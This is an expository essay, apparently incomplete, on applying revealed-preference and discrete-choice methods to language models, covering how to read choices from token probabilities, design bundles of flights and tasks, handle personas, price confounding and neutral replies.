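# Inferring a language model's preferences from choices between bundles with controlled differences

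## What choices can reveal, and what counts as a choice by a language model

Economists use revealed-preference analysis to work out how much people value the features of goods. Subjects choose between options whose features the experimenter has deliberately varied, and their choices show how much of one feature they will give up to get more of another. Since about 2023, researchers have put questions of the same form to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know how a model trades price against comfort, a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, or return against risk. People already delegate such decisions to models, and Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that someone who delegates a decision cannot specify in advance how to settle every trade-off it will raise. The model's defaults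 settle the trade-offs that the instructions don't cover.

### What one answer shows

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asks several models to choose between two flights. Flight A takes five hours and costs $200, and flight B takes two hours and costs $350. The model may reply only with the letter of the flight it prefers.

Suppose the model replies B, the flight that costs $150 more and saves three hours. If only price and time affected the answer, the model values an hour at $50 or more. If it had replied A, the figure would be $50 or less. One answer gives only a bound, because a chooser who values an hour at $51 and one who values it at $5,000 would both pick B.

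Some vocabulary makes this exact. Each flight is a *bundle*, an option described by its values on several *attributes*. Price and duration are the attributes here, and $200 and $350 are two *levels* of price. A *utility function* gives every bundle a number, chosen so that the bundle with the higher number is the one the chooser picks. It summarizes choices and makes no claim about feelings (whether a model has preferences in a mental sense is a separate question). The simplest utility function for the flights is

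U = β_price × price + β_time × hours

where each β is a *weight*, the change in utility that comes with one more dollar or one more hour. Both weights should be negative. Choosing B means that U(B) exceeds U(A), so 150 × β_price is greater than 3 × β_time. Dividing by the negative β_price turns the inequality around and leaves β_time / β_price > 50. That ratio is a *rate of exchange*, and because one side of it is money it is also a *willingness to pay*, in dollars per hour.

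A second question with one controlled change narrows the range. Suppose flight B now costs $410 and nothing else changes, so the three hours cost $70 each. If the model switches to A, its rate lies between $50 and $70, and a third question with B at $380 cuts that interval in half. At some rate in the interval, the model is *indifferent*, meaning that the two bundles have the same utility. This search becomes cumbersome with more than two attributes, so experimenters vary all the attributes across many questions and fit the weights together. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, using 240 pairs of hotel rooms that differ on seven attributes, including the floor and the cancellation terms.

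Choices like these reveal the ratio of the weights but not their absolute size, because multiplying both weights by ten would not change any choice between flights. The same limit applies in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), where models read a clinical case and then declare the patient ill, declare the patient well, or defer. The decisions show how heavily a model weighs a missed illness relative to a false alarm, but not the absolute weight of either. The flight formula also relies on two assumptions that can fail. One is *additivity*, which means that each attribute contributes separately to the total, and the other is that the fifth hour in the air is as bad as the second.

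Mohammadi's question is a *forced choice*, with no room for "equal" or "it depends". Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gave 24 models those two extra replies when asking them to rank values such as truthfulness and privacy against each other. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral. "It depends" is not the same as indifference, and abstract values are vaguer than flights with prices. Still, the same forced "B" may come from a model with a strong leaning or from one with hardly any.

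### Where the method comes from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer demand on observable behaviour. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals a preference for the first, and the economist doesn't have to guess what the shopper was thinking. Samuelson also proposed a test of consistency, which the shopper fails by buying the second basket on another day when the first is affordable. Economists later extended this test to longer cycles of choices and called it the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

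Samuelson considered choices between baskets of goods. Kelvin Lancaster argued in 1966 that people want goods for their characteristics, so a buyer values a flight for its price, duration and departure time. Weights on characteristics are therefore useful beyond the options in the experiment. Someone who knows a buyer's weights on price and duration can predict the buyer's choice between two flights that no airline has offered yet.

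Real people also choose differently when they face the same options twice. In the early 1970s, Daniel McFadden gave economists a workable way to model this. In a *random utility model*, the chooser picks the option with the highest sum of a systematic utility and a random term, so a large gap in systematic utility makes the choice nearly certain and a small gap leaves it close to even. Most studies of language models use the *logit* version, which assumes a particular distribution for the random term. Marketing researchers reached a similar design through mathematical psychology and call it *conjoint analysis*. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes how conjoint analysis moved from asking people to rate whole products to asking them to choose between products. This literature calls the separate contribution of each attribute level a "part-worth utility".

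### What counts as a choice

A shopper's choice is a purchase. A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. At each step it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary (the statistical model above takes its name from the same mathematics) and turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers have called three different things from this process a choice.

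The simplest kind of choice is a sampled answer. The model draws a token according to its probabilities, and the researcher records the letter. Anyone with access to a model can collect sampled answers, and repeating the question gives a frequency. The researcher can also read the probability of each letter directly, which takes only one run of the model when its developer has published the weights. These probabilities give much more information than a single answer. On the flight question above, Mohammadi found a probability of 0.438 for the cheaper flight with Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, and 0.915 with Google's Gemma 4 12B. A single sampled answer would most likely have been B from Muse Glimmer and A from Gemma. The probabilities also show that, under that wording, Muse Glimmer was close to indifferent at $50 an hour and Gemma was not.

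Buchanan and Foster give this reading a formal basis by proving that a model's rule for turning scores into tokens is mathematically identical to a random utility model, in which the scores are the systematic utility and the random draw supplies the noise. McFadden had to estimate the systematic part from people's behaviour, but in an open-weight model it can be read directly. The proof is sound but limited, because it holds for any softmax over any set of tokens, even in a model whose choices make no sense. Within one prompt, the scores always put the options in a consistent order. Whether the same weights explain the scores in another prompt with different prices is an empirical question, and Buchanan and Foster treat it as one.

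Reading probabilities also has practical problems. A model can put some of the probability on tokens that aren't among the options. When Buchanan and Foster asked Llama 3.1 70B to pick a portfolio, it put about a quarter of the probability on tokens other than "A" and "B". Their study also leaves out models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For those models, the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning they have just written, so measuring it once misses the variation between chains of reasoning, and sampling whole responses is safer.

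The third kind of choice is an action taken with tools. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), the model works as an agent in a web browser with two product pages open in separate tabs. The experimenters crossed 50 pairs of products with ten interventions on the pages and three conditions, and reran some pairs after matching their ratings and prices. This setup is closer to how people use shopping agents, but it gives the experimenters less control because the agent decides what to read. If the agent never scrolls down to the delivery terms, a weight of zero on delivery shows only that it did not read them.

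### The chooser is a model together with its prompt

*Temperature* controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by it before computing probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores and a high one narrows them. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.438 at temperature 1 and B the rest. It will answer B in about 56 of 100 tries at that temperature, and in all 100 at temperature zero. Buchanan and Foster keep the temperature at 1 to preserve the original scale of the scores. Reusens and colleagues set it to zero and had to leave out the GPT-5 models, which do not allow that setting. Their fitted model still includes a random term, but it represents differences between pairs of rooms that the seven attributes do not capture. Two studies can therefore report the same amount of "noise" but use the word for unrelated things.

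As Mohammadi stresses, a model's probability of answering "A" is a fixed function of the exact text it is given, including the line breaks. Asking the same question a thousand times measures that probability very well but doesn't show how the model would answer a reworded question. The text usually includes a *system prompt* (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) and may include a *persona* (a description of whom the model is to speak or act for).

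Personas can change the results a great deal. In the hotel study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated willingness to pay for access to the hotel's club was HK$849 when it had no information about the guest. When a persona described the guest as on a business trip with the company paying for everything, the estimate rose to HK$92,562, although the rooms cost at most HK$3,200 a night. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the weight on price, so it becomes very large when price barely affects the choices, and this estimate shouldn't be read as a price. When the persona instead described a student travelling as cheaply as possible, the model chose the cheaper room every time, and Reusens and colleagues could not estimate any weights.

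A good assistant should respond to facts like these. The reaction Mohammadi found in Gemma 4 12B is harder to defend. One sentence saying only that the respondent was a consumer lowered its probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to near one half. A persona can also do more than rescale the weights. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 27B choose between tasks, first with no persona and then as an "evil" character, and fitted a utility to every task in each condition. The two sets of utilities had a correlation of −0.146.

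A weight describes a model together with its prompt and settings. "GPT-4o values club access at HK$1,349" is shorthand for a statement about one version of GPT-4o at temperature zero with one prompt template. The shorthand is safe only if someone has varied the template and found that the figure holds.

### Imitating people, choosing for a user, choosing for itself

A language model answering the flight question won't take the flight itself. When it answers B, it may be reproducing what travellers tend to say, recommending what would suit the person asking, or (less plausibly for flights) following a preference of its own. Studies often conflate these possibilities, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

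Market researchers mostly want language models to imitate human customers. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) builds "digital twins" of customers for conjoint analysis, in the hope that companies could run experiments without recruiting anyone. Researchers can test the imitation by comparing the model's choices with those of real people offered the same bundles, ideally in data the model cannot have seen in training. Results so far are mixed. Mohammadi's review cites work by Brand and colleagues in which willingness to pay derived from models was sometimes close to human estimates, often inaccurate and in some cases of the wrong sign. It also cites nineteen preregistered studies in which digital twins were only modestly more accurate than the base model. Plausible behavior is little evidence that a model chooses as people do. The simulated customers in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025)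 put a product in the cart in every session and rated their satisfaction at 3.97 out of 5, but their product choices still diverged from those of human shoppers.

When a model chooses for a user, its choices should be judged by that user's preferences. Reusens and colleagues report figures from guests of a Hong Kong hotel beside their estimates, but only to help readers interpret them. They are right to be careful, because an assistant that matched the average guest perfectly would serve a student on a budget badly. A better test is to tell the model what the user cares about and then check whether its choices imply those weights. Yamin and colleagues did this with diagnoses, giving four models explicit costs for each type of error and then estimating the costs implied by their decisions. All four had trouble adopting the costs they were given. When the user hasn't stated any preferences,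 researchers can only describe the model's default. The twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's study were all risk-averse, but their degree of risk aversion differed by a factor of nearly four, and we can't say which of them was right without knowing the investor.

That study also shows how easy it is to confuse the targets. Its prompt begins "You have two options for your annual financial portfolio", which treats the model as the investor, but the paper interprets the answers as the model's attitude when handling someone else's money. This interpretation assumes that the model would choose the same way if the prompt said the portfolio belonged to a client.

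Some studies have a model choose for itself. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) offered 20 models a choice between tasks, such as converting 40 temperatures or 80, and then had them do the task they picked. A claim about a model's own preferences can rest on stability and prediction. The model should make the same trade-off under other wordings and prompts, and the estimated weights should forecast what it does in settings very unlike the questionnaire. This standard is more demanding than a comparison with a human sample or a user's instructions, neither of which applies here.

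### Two meanings of "revealed"

Economists and language model researchers use the terms *stated* and *revealed* preferences differently. In economics, choices between hypothetical options show stated preferences, because nobody has to live with the result, while real purchases show revealed preferences. Brauner therefore calls conjoint analysis "a family of stated-preference methods", and the flight question is a stated-preference question by the same definition. Language model researchers would mostly call it a revealed-preference question, though they also disagree among themselves about how to use the terms.

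| Source | "Stated" | "Revealed" |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, as in Brauner | Choices between described options | Choices with real consequences, such as purchases |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Comparisons of values in the abstract | Choices in detailed but hypothetical dilemmas |
| Yamin and colleagues | The costs a model says it applies | The costs that its decisions on described cases imply |
| Wang and colleagues | Choices with nothing to follow | Choices that the model must then carry out |

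Wang and colleagues argue for the strict usage. They object that an earlier study called a model's answer to a trolley problem "revealed" even though the model had no reason to think it was controlling a trolley. Their own design borrows from experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because an experimenter who pays people knows beforehand that they want money, while whether a model cares about converting 40 temperatures or 80 is part of what the experiment is meant to test. Having the model carry out the task does rule out the possibility that it named an option it would never act on, which is reason enough to record whether a choice had consequences.

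From here on, a *revealed preference* is one inferred from what a model chooses, even if nothing follows from the choice. A *stated preference* is what the model says when asked what it values or how much weight it gives to different things. Where it bears on the result, we also say whether the choice was hypothetical or the model had to act on it.

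## Choosing the attributes and building the bundles

An experimenter who wants to learn how a model trades off price against travel time must decide six things before sending any prompts: whose preferences to measure, which attributes to vary, how far apart to set the levels, which bundles to pair, what replies to allow, and how many questions to ask. Economists call a survey built this way a *discrete choice experiment*. Most of their advice applies to language models, though some of it exists only because people get tired. All of it depends on the assumption that changing a stated price changes nothing else about the option, which is riskier with a model than with a person.

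### From the target to the levels

How the experimenter describes the chooser depends on what the experiment is meant to measure. To measure the model's default when it books for someone, the prompt should ask for a booking without describing the traveller. To test how well the model imitates people, the prompt should describe the travellers and flights in the human data. To study the model's own preferences, it should offer tasks instead of flights.

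The attributes should be things that could change the decision and that the experimenter can vary separately. Brauner's survey software allows at most six attributes, with two to four levels each, on the grounds that people tire beyond that. The evidence for a limit is thin. *Environmental Valuation with Discrete Choice Experiments* (Mariel, Hoyos and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies that went up to six and seven attributes without making people's choices less consistent. Both studies added attributes by splitting existing ones, such as travel time into free-flowing and congested time, so they provide little evidence about adding new content. A model that gets each question in a fresh conversation cannot tire during a survey. A better reason to keep its list short is that an attribute may count for more once the prompt mentions it.

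Levels have to be spaced so that choices switch. If a flight that saves three hours costs $205 and the slower one costs $200, almost any chooser takes the faster flight. If the faster flight costs $3,000, almost none does. Neither question reveals much about the value of an hour. *Quantifying Benefit-Risk Trade-Offs Toward Prophylactic Treatment Among Adult Patients With Hemophilia A* checked for patients who had picked the option with the better level of one particular attribute in all seven of their questions. Those choices show which attribute mattered most to a patient, but not how much of another attribute would make up for it. The model playing a budget student in the hotel experiment behaved the same way. When this happens, the experimenter can narrow the gap on the dominant attribute or widen the gaps on the others. A pilot with a handful of prices usually shows where choices switch.

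Very wide ranges also have a drawback, since Mariel and colleagues report that people choose less consistently when the levels are far apart. Testing whether the fifth hour in the air is as bad as the second requires at least three levels of flight time.

### Eight flights and 28 pairs

Suppose a flight costs $200 or $350, takes two or five hours, and has a refundable or non-refundable ticket. Combining these levels in every possible way gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 bundles, which form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. Twelve of these pairs differ on one attribute, twelve on two, and four on all three.

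In 19 of the 28 pairs, one flight is at least as good as the other on every attribute and better on at least one, assuming that cheaper, faster and refundable are better. These *dominance pairs* are the twelve pairs that differ on one attribute, six of those that differ on two, and the pair of the best and worst flights. The other nine are *trade-off pairs*, in which the chooser has to give something up.

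The variable p is the utility gained by paying $200 instead of $350, t is the gain from flying two hours instead of five, and r is the gain from a refundable ticket. In the logit model, the log-odds of choosing a flight equal its utility minus the other flight's. The last column gives the choice probabilities for an invented model with p = 2, t = 3 and r = 1.

| First flight | Second flight | Same in both | Log-odds of the first | Probability of the first |
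|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200, 5 h | $350, 2 h | refundable | p − t | 0.27 |
| $200, 5 h | $350, 2 h | non-refundable | p − t | 0.27 |
| $200, non-refundable | $350, refundable | 2 h | p − r | 0.73 |
| $200, non-refundable | $350, refundable | 5 h | p − r | 0.73 |
| 2 h, non-refundable | 5 h, refundable | $200 | t − r | 0.88 |
| 2 h, non-refundable | 5 h, refundable | $350 | t − r | 0.88 |
| $200, 5 h, non-refundable | $350, 2 h, refundable | nothing | p − t − r | 0.12 |
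| $350, 2 h, non-refundable | $200, 5 h, refundable | nothing | t − p − r | 0.50 |
| $350, 5 h, refundable | $200, 2 h, non-refundable | nothing | r − p − t | 0.02 |

A researcher who sees only the probabilities can recover the utilities from them. The first row gives p − t = −1, and the seventh gives p − t − r = −2, so r is 1. The third row gives p − r = 1, so p is 2, and t is then 3. Since p is the utility of saving $150, one unit of utility is worth $75. Refundability is worth $75, and the three hours are worth $225, or $75 an hour.

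The first six rows are not enough to determine these figures. They contain only differences between p, t and r, which stay the same if the same number is added to all three. The pairs that differ on all three attributes supply the missing information. If we recorded only the more frequent answer to each question, the nine pairs would show only how p, t and r rank and whether the largest exceeds the other two combined.

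The first six rows contain three questions, each asked once with the shared attribute at its better level and once at its worse level. If the attributes contribute additively to a bundle's value, the model should give the same answer both times. A model that gives price more weight when the ticket is non-refundable would answer the two versions differently. A later test of additivity uses these pairs.

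Dominance pairs check whether the chooser has understood the question. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of the students in each profession chose the worse option. The researchers kept those answers in the data because an apparently irrational choice can follow from a legitimate decision rule. Such a choice can also come from the random term. The invented model above would pick the non-refundable ticket over an otherwise identical refundable one 27% of the time, because r is small, but the worst flight over the best only about once in 400. To account for this, *Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision on Preferences*, a study of newborn screening, used its fitted logit to predict how often people would fail the dominance question.

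The kinds of dominance pairs a language model fails can suggest why it fails them. A model that fails all kinds equally may be misreading the format. If it fails mainly when the better flight is also the cheaper one, it may be treating a low price as a bad sign.

### Designs that are too large to ask in full

Suppose that every $200 flight in the experiment took five hours and every $350 flight took two. Price and duration would be perfectly correlated, so the experimenter could estimate p − t from the answers, but not p or t separately. A difference of −1 is consistent with p = 2 and t = 3, which would make an hour worth $75, and also with p = 5 and t = 6, which would make it worth $60. Attributes in real markets are often correlated like this, and the main advantage of an experiment over sales records is that the experimenter can vary them independently. In an *orthogonal* design, knowing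 the level of one attribute doesn't help predict the level of another. The eight flights are orthogonal because they form a *full factorial*, which contains every combination of levels.

Full factorial designs grow quickly with each added attribute or level. *Understanding preferences for HIV care and treatment in Zambia* had four attributes with three levels and one with two, which makes 162 possible clinics and 13,041 pairs. No patient could answer that many questions, so the researchers used an orthogonal fraction of the design. This meant they could not tell whether the weight on one attribute depends on the level of another.

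The eight flights show where that information goes. An orthogonal half of the design keeps four of them:

- $200, 2 h, refundable
- $200, 5 h, non-refundable
- $350, 2 h, non-refundable
- $350, 5 h, refundable

Each price still appears once with each duration and once with each kind of ticket. Now suppose that a model gives a bonus to a flight that is both cheap and fast. Only the first flight earns the bonus, and it is also the only one that is good on all three attributes. An analysis that assumes additivity therefore overstates each of p, t and r by half the bonus, and nothing in the four flights could reveal the mistake.

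Researchers use fractions mostly because people tire of answering questions, but 13,041 short prompts are manageable for a language model. A researcher with a small design should ask about every pair, to keep the ability to detect such bonuses. A fraction still makes sense for larger designs. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* has six attributes with three levels each, which make 729 bundles and 265,356 pairs, and it used 32 choice sets, eight per respondent.

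Some researchers choose the questions that should give the most precise estimates of the weights. These *efficient* designs need a guess at the weights beforehand, since a question provides little information when its answer is predictable. *An information ecology approach to preferences for online medical consultation platforms* used an orthogonal design instead because no reliable guess was available, and a bad one can make the estimates worse. With a language model, a quick pilot will supply the guess.

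An efficient set of questions can leave out useful checks. In *Preferences for interventions designed to increase cervical screening uptake*, the two options in a question never shared a level, so the women had to weigh every attribute at once. For the eight flights, this rule leaves only the last three rows of the table and the pair of best against worst. The three trade-off rows are just enough to calculate p, t and r if the attributes add up. But the rule removes the matched questions in the first six rows, which are the simplest test of whether the attributes add up.

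### Switching points and budget lines

An *adaptive* search narrows down the value of an hour question by question, as with the first flights. It asks few questions whose answers are obvious, and halving an interval of $0 to $160 five times leaves a range of $5. But one stray answer leaves the search in the wrong half of the interval, and later questions can't correct the error. The invented model, for example, values an hour at $75 and should take the faster flight at $50 an hour, but 27% of the time it won't. It is safer to read the probability of each letter, or to repeat each question, and find the price at which the probability of choosing the fast flight crosses one half. For the invented model, that price is $425.

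Each search finds one rate of exchange, with the other attributes held at particular levels. The experimenter should also ask each question in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may try to stay consistent with them.

For things that come in any quantity, one question can offer a whole line of bundles. Suppose a model has to spend exactly $120 on a meeting, with coffees at $2 and sandwiches at $6. Its options are all the combinations that satisfy

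2 × coffees + 6 × sandwiches = 120

If the model orders 42 coffees and 6 sandwiches, it has passed over everything else on this *budget line*, including 60 coffees with no food. If utility changes smoothly with the quantities and the chosen point is not at an end of the line, one more sandwich must be worth three coffees to the model at that point. Otherwise it could have done better by moving a few dollars from one item to the other. Changing the prices changes the line, and choices from lines that cross can contradict each other, so this format is suitable for testing GARP. The model must also do the arithmetic correctly, since an order that costs $134 violates the budget. A model that always spends half the money on each item may be following a rule of thumb instead of weighing sandwiches against coffee.

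### What changes along with a price

The experimenter can change the price in the prompt and leave everything else the same, but the model may assume that a $350 flight is better than a cheaper one in ways the prompt doesn't mention. People do this too. Mariel and colleagues describe a study in which respondents seemed more likely to treat cost as a sign of quality when they faced four or five alternatives besides the status quo.

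This inference distorts the weight on price. Suppose that utility also depends on comfort, which the prompt leaves out, and that each extra dollar raises the comfort the model assumes by k. One more dollar in the text then changes utility by

β_price + k × β_comfort

If β_price is −0.02 and the second term is +0.015, the experimenter measures −0.005. An hour with a weight of −1 then appears to be worth $200 instead of $50. Every willingness to pay in the study is four times too large, because each one is calculated by dividing by the weight on price.

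Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, give a causal account of the problem. They study simulated shoppers who see one product at one price and either buy it or don't. When an experimenter sets a price at random for a human shopper, the shopper's income and memory of past prices stay the same. But a simulated shopper exists only in the text, so the model infers who is shopping and where partly from the price. In the training data, high prices go together with expensive shops and expensive rival brands.

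The same prompt can therefore ask two questions. One is what the shopper would do if somebody set the price at d. The other is what shoppers do when the price happens to be d. Writing Y for a purchase, D for the price and u for the unstated circumstances, the two answers are

P(Y | do(D = d)) = Σ P(Y | d, u) × P(u)

P(Y | D = d) = Σ P(Y | d, u) × P(u | d)

where each sum runs over the possible circumstances. An experiment is after the first, which averages over circumstances as they are in general. The second averages over the circumstances that usually accompany that price. Since both questions reach the model as identical text but have different correct answers, even a perfect model must get one of them wrong. This part of the argument is sound and will not expire with better models. It leaves open which question a given model answers, and how far apart the two answers are.

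Gui and Toubia took 40 grocery products and varied the price of each in eleven steps, from zero to twice its regular price. GPT-4o mini first filled in missing facts, and when the current price was higher, it gave higher prices for the last purchase and for a rival brand, as well as a later expiry date. The model and about 1,000 people then said whether they would buy the product. People bought less as the price went up, while the model's purchases rose and then fell, even when the price of zero was excluded.

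The link between these two findings is plausible but indirect. The model filled in the blanks under one set of prompts and made its purchases under another, so the experiment doesn't show that it used an assumed rival price to decide what to buy. A small model that handles unusual prices badly could also produce a bent curve.

The model's assumptions about unstated details affect a choice between two flights less than a decision whether to buy one. Assumptions about the season or the route apply to both flights, so they cancel out of the difference in utility. Assumptions about comfort can differ between the flights, so they don't cancel. Assumptions about the traveller may not cancel either, because two expensive flights can suggest a business trip, and a business traveller gives more weight to time.

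Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured shifts of this last kind in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In one experiment, a simulated user of a given age and sex talked to a chatbot that either praised or criticized a book. The researchers then asked for facts about the user that no conversation could change in a real person, such as race and citizenship, and compared the answers between the two versions. They used the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies. If a simulated traveller is on business in 20% of the answers at low prices and in 50% at high ones, the distance is 0.3. Lin and colleagues found substantial distances in most of the models and settings they tried. Random sampling alone pushes the distance above zero, so a flight study using this check should also compare two batches of answers to an unchanged prompt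 as a baseline.

### Two remedies and what they cost

Stating an attribute keeps the model from having to guess it, but can also make the model give it too much weight. When Gui and Toubia told simulated shoppers that a rival to Coca-Cola cost $8.26, the shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than that and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't know the rival's price, but the prompt made it hard to ignore. Psychologists call this kind of overweighting *focalism*.

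Adding many facts has a similar effect. Gui and Toubia compared the model's purchase probabilities with those of a panel of real consumers while adding facts about each consumer to the prompt. With 14 demographic facts, the average error was 0.225. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut it to 0.097. Further scores for patience, financial literacy and attitudes to the environment mostly made things worse, and with 25 facts the error was 0.203. Lin and colleagues found much the same in a survey experiment that used a different measure. Adding the user's region, income, education and marital status at first increased the distance for several models, while facts closely tied to the question reduced it. For flights, it seems best to state the few things most closely tied to price, such as the cabin, the legroom and who is paying, and to leave out the rest of the traveller's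 background.

The other remedy is to tell the model that the levels are random. Gui and Toubia's revised prompt explains that each customer sees one price, drawn uniformly from a stated range. This rules out the observational reading, at least if the model uses this information. Errors fell by 1% to over 60% across the models they tried, with some reduction for every model. GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, but it still predicted human behavior poorly. Training it on human answers about other groups of products, with the randomization stated throughout, reduced the error to 0.113.

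It is hard to say how much of the gain came from mentioning randomization, because the revised prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. That role is reasonable for studying human behaviour, but in a study of how the model itself decides for a user, it would measure the model's forecasts instead of its decisions. A sentence such as "price, duration and ticket type were assigned at random, and the flights are otherwise identical" would mention randomization while keeping the original role. However, it would also reveal that the question is part of an experiment and which attributes are being studied. Researchers normally hide both from human subjects to keep them from trying to give the expected answer.

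No single version of the prompt solves all of these problems, so a researcher can ask about the same pairs with the bare prompt, with the missing facts stated, and with the randomization explained. If the model trades money for time at about $75 an hour in all three versions, that rate is unlikely to rest on hidden guesses about comfort. If the rate falls from $200 to $50 once the prompt specifies the legroom, the $200 reflected assumptions about legroom as well as the value of an hour.

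### Allowing "equal" and "it depends"

Most studies force a choice between A and B because it always produces usable data. Mahajan and colleagues show how much can depend on forcing the choice. They built on LitmusValues, an earlier framework that ranks 16 values drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Stated rankings came from asking a model which of two values should generally take priority, using all 240 ordered pairs and five wordings. Revealed rankings came from 3,000 dilemmas in which a model had to pick one of two actions. Each pick counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other, and a rating system borrowed from chess turned these results into a ranking.

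The researchers then compared the two rankings for each model with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and around 0 when they are unrelated. They did this under three formats:

| Stated question | Dilemma | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Correlations varied widely between models |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Forced | Much higher; Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 |
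| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

A researcher could thus report that Llama 3.1 405B mostly acts on its stated values or that it mostly ignores them, depending on whether the questions about those values offered four replies or two. In the dilemmas, the Llama models largely still picked an action when they were allowed not to. The 8-billion-parameter Mistral models gave neutral replies to nearly every dilemma, which left too few decisions to produce a ranking.

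The rankings leave out every neutral answer. In the table's middle row, dropping these weak comparisons removes noise from the stated ranking, which probably explains the improvement. In the bottom row, it removes most of the dilemmas. A ranking built on the rest would correlate poorly with any other ranking, so the low figures are not evidence that models act against their values. Mahajan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend modelling neutral answers instead of discarding them.

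Two other results are weaker. Among the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, more capable models had higher correlations in the middle format (rank correlation 0.58, p = 0.02). But the Pearson correlation for the same data was 0.42 (p = 0.11), and the other two formats showed no such pattern. The researchers also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt and told it to follow the ranking strictly in the dilemmas. A few small models became somewhat more consistent with their ranking, but many became less consistent, including all the Claude models.

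"Equal" answers are especially worth keeping for bundles. If a model calls the $200 and $350 flights equal, that one answer implies that it values an hour at about $50, whereas "B" gives only a lower bound. The logit model can accommodate "equal" with one extra number, a threshold below which a gap in utility produces that answer. "It depends" needs different treatment because it usually means that the question leaves something out. If a model gives that answer in a pilot study, the experimenter can ask what it depends on and add the fact to the prompt.

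A forced question with the letter probabilities recorded is a reasonable main format, since an even split indicates that the preference is weak. But an even split could reflect either indifference or a missing fact, so the experimenter should also ask the model about some of the same pairs with all four replies available.

Practice questions and sample answers are best left out where possible. *Guidance or Misdirection?* cites evidence that practice questions can anchor people on the first levels they see and so shift their willingness to pay. Gui and Toubia's purchase prompt ended with the sample reply "purchase".

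### Choices that the model carries out

People often say they would pay more for a hypothetical option than they do when the money is real. In theory, a single choice between two options gives people an incentive to answer truthfully, but Mariel and colleagues consider it an open question whether this holds for a long series of such choices. The theory also assumes that the chooser cares about the outcome. A language model choosing an imaginary flight for nobody in particular has no obvious reason to misreport its preference or to choose carefully.

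A choice has consequences only if the experimenter offers something that can happen within the conversation, such as the tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The eight-bundle design transfers easily to tasks, which could involve converting 40 or 80 temperatures, with or without a written explanation, in a table or in running text. The experimenter has to tell the model before it chooses that it will do the task it picks. Each pair also needs its own conversation, so that the finished work from one choice isn't in the prompt for the next.

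Having the model do the tasks it chooses makes it harder to control the differences between bundles. Eighty conversions also mean a longer reply and more chances to make a mistake, so a model that avoids them may be avoiding errors rather than effort. The experiment also becomes more expensive, because the model has to do a task after every choice. Experimenters who pay people often carry out only one of their choices, picked at random afterwards, and tell them so in advance. The same method would work here if the model believes what it is told.

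The most useful comparison gives the same model the same bundles twice, once as a hypothetical question and once as a choice after which it must do the task it chose. The difference in log-odds estimates the effect of the consequence, provided that the sentence announcing the task doesn't itself change the answer. If the two versions agree, the hypothetical questions, which are easier to run, are good enough for bundles of that kind. Agreement on temperature conversions would not show that hypothetical questions are good enough for flights, which have no enacted version to compare. A shopping agent that puts a product in the cart of a mock store is an intermediate case, because it performs the action but nobody receives the product.

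### How many questions

Estimating three unknown gains takes at least three informative answers, and further answers make the estimates more precise or test the assumptions. Mohammadi used sixteen questions for each product category, with two attributes. The budget limits how many questions a model can be asked. People can answer more questions than many researchers fear, and Mariel and colleagues cite a study that gave each respondent 26 questions and found no clear signs of fatigue.

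With sampled answers, precision depends on how close the choice is. If the model chooses each option equally often, a hundred samples give the log-odds with a standard error of 0.2. If it answers the same way 98 times out of 100, the standard error is about 0.7, so questions near the switching point give the most information per sample. The nine trade-off pairs, each in both orders and in five wordings, make 90 prompts. That means 9,000 sampled answers at a hundred per prompt, or 90 runs if the researcher can read the probabilities directly. The researcher should cover all the orders and wordings before adding repetitions.

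Mariel and colleagues recommend testing the design on simulated data before collecting real answers. The researcher invents a chooser with known weights, generates its answers from the logit model, estimates the weights from those answers, and repeats this a few hundred times. If the simulated chooser values an hour at $75 but the estimates range from $40 to $200, the design needs more questions or better levels.

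## Checking that the attributes, and not the wording, drive the answer

The calculations with the eight flights assume that two prompts describing the same pair of bundles lead to the same choice. The utility function gives weights only to price, hours and ticket type. But a language model computes the probability of "A" from the whole text, including details such as the comma after the price, so the assumption may not hold.

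A *presentation effect* is a change in the model's choice when the same bundles are presented differently. Psychologists hold questionnaires to a standard called parallel-forms reliability, which requires two versions of a test to give similar results. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats presentation effects in language models as failures of this standard. It cites work in which models got different personality profiles depending on whether the reply options had letters or numbers, and other work in which trivial changes made models switch answers more than 70% of the time.

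### Why asking again doesn't help

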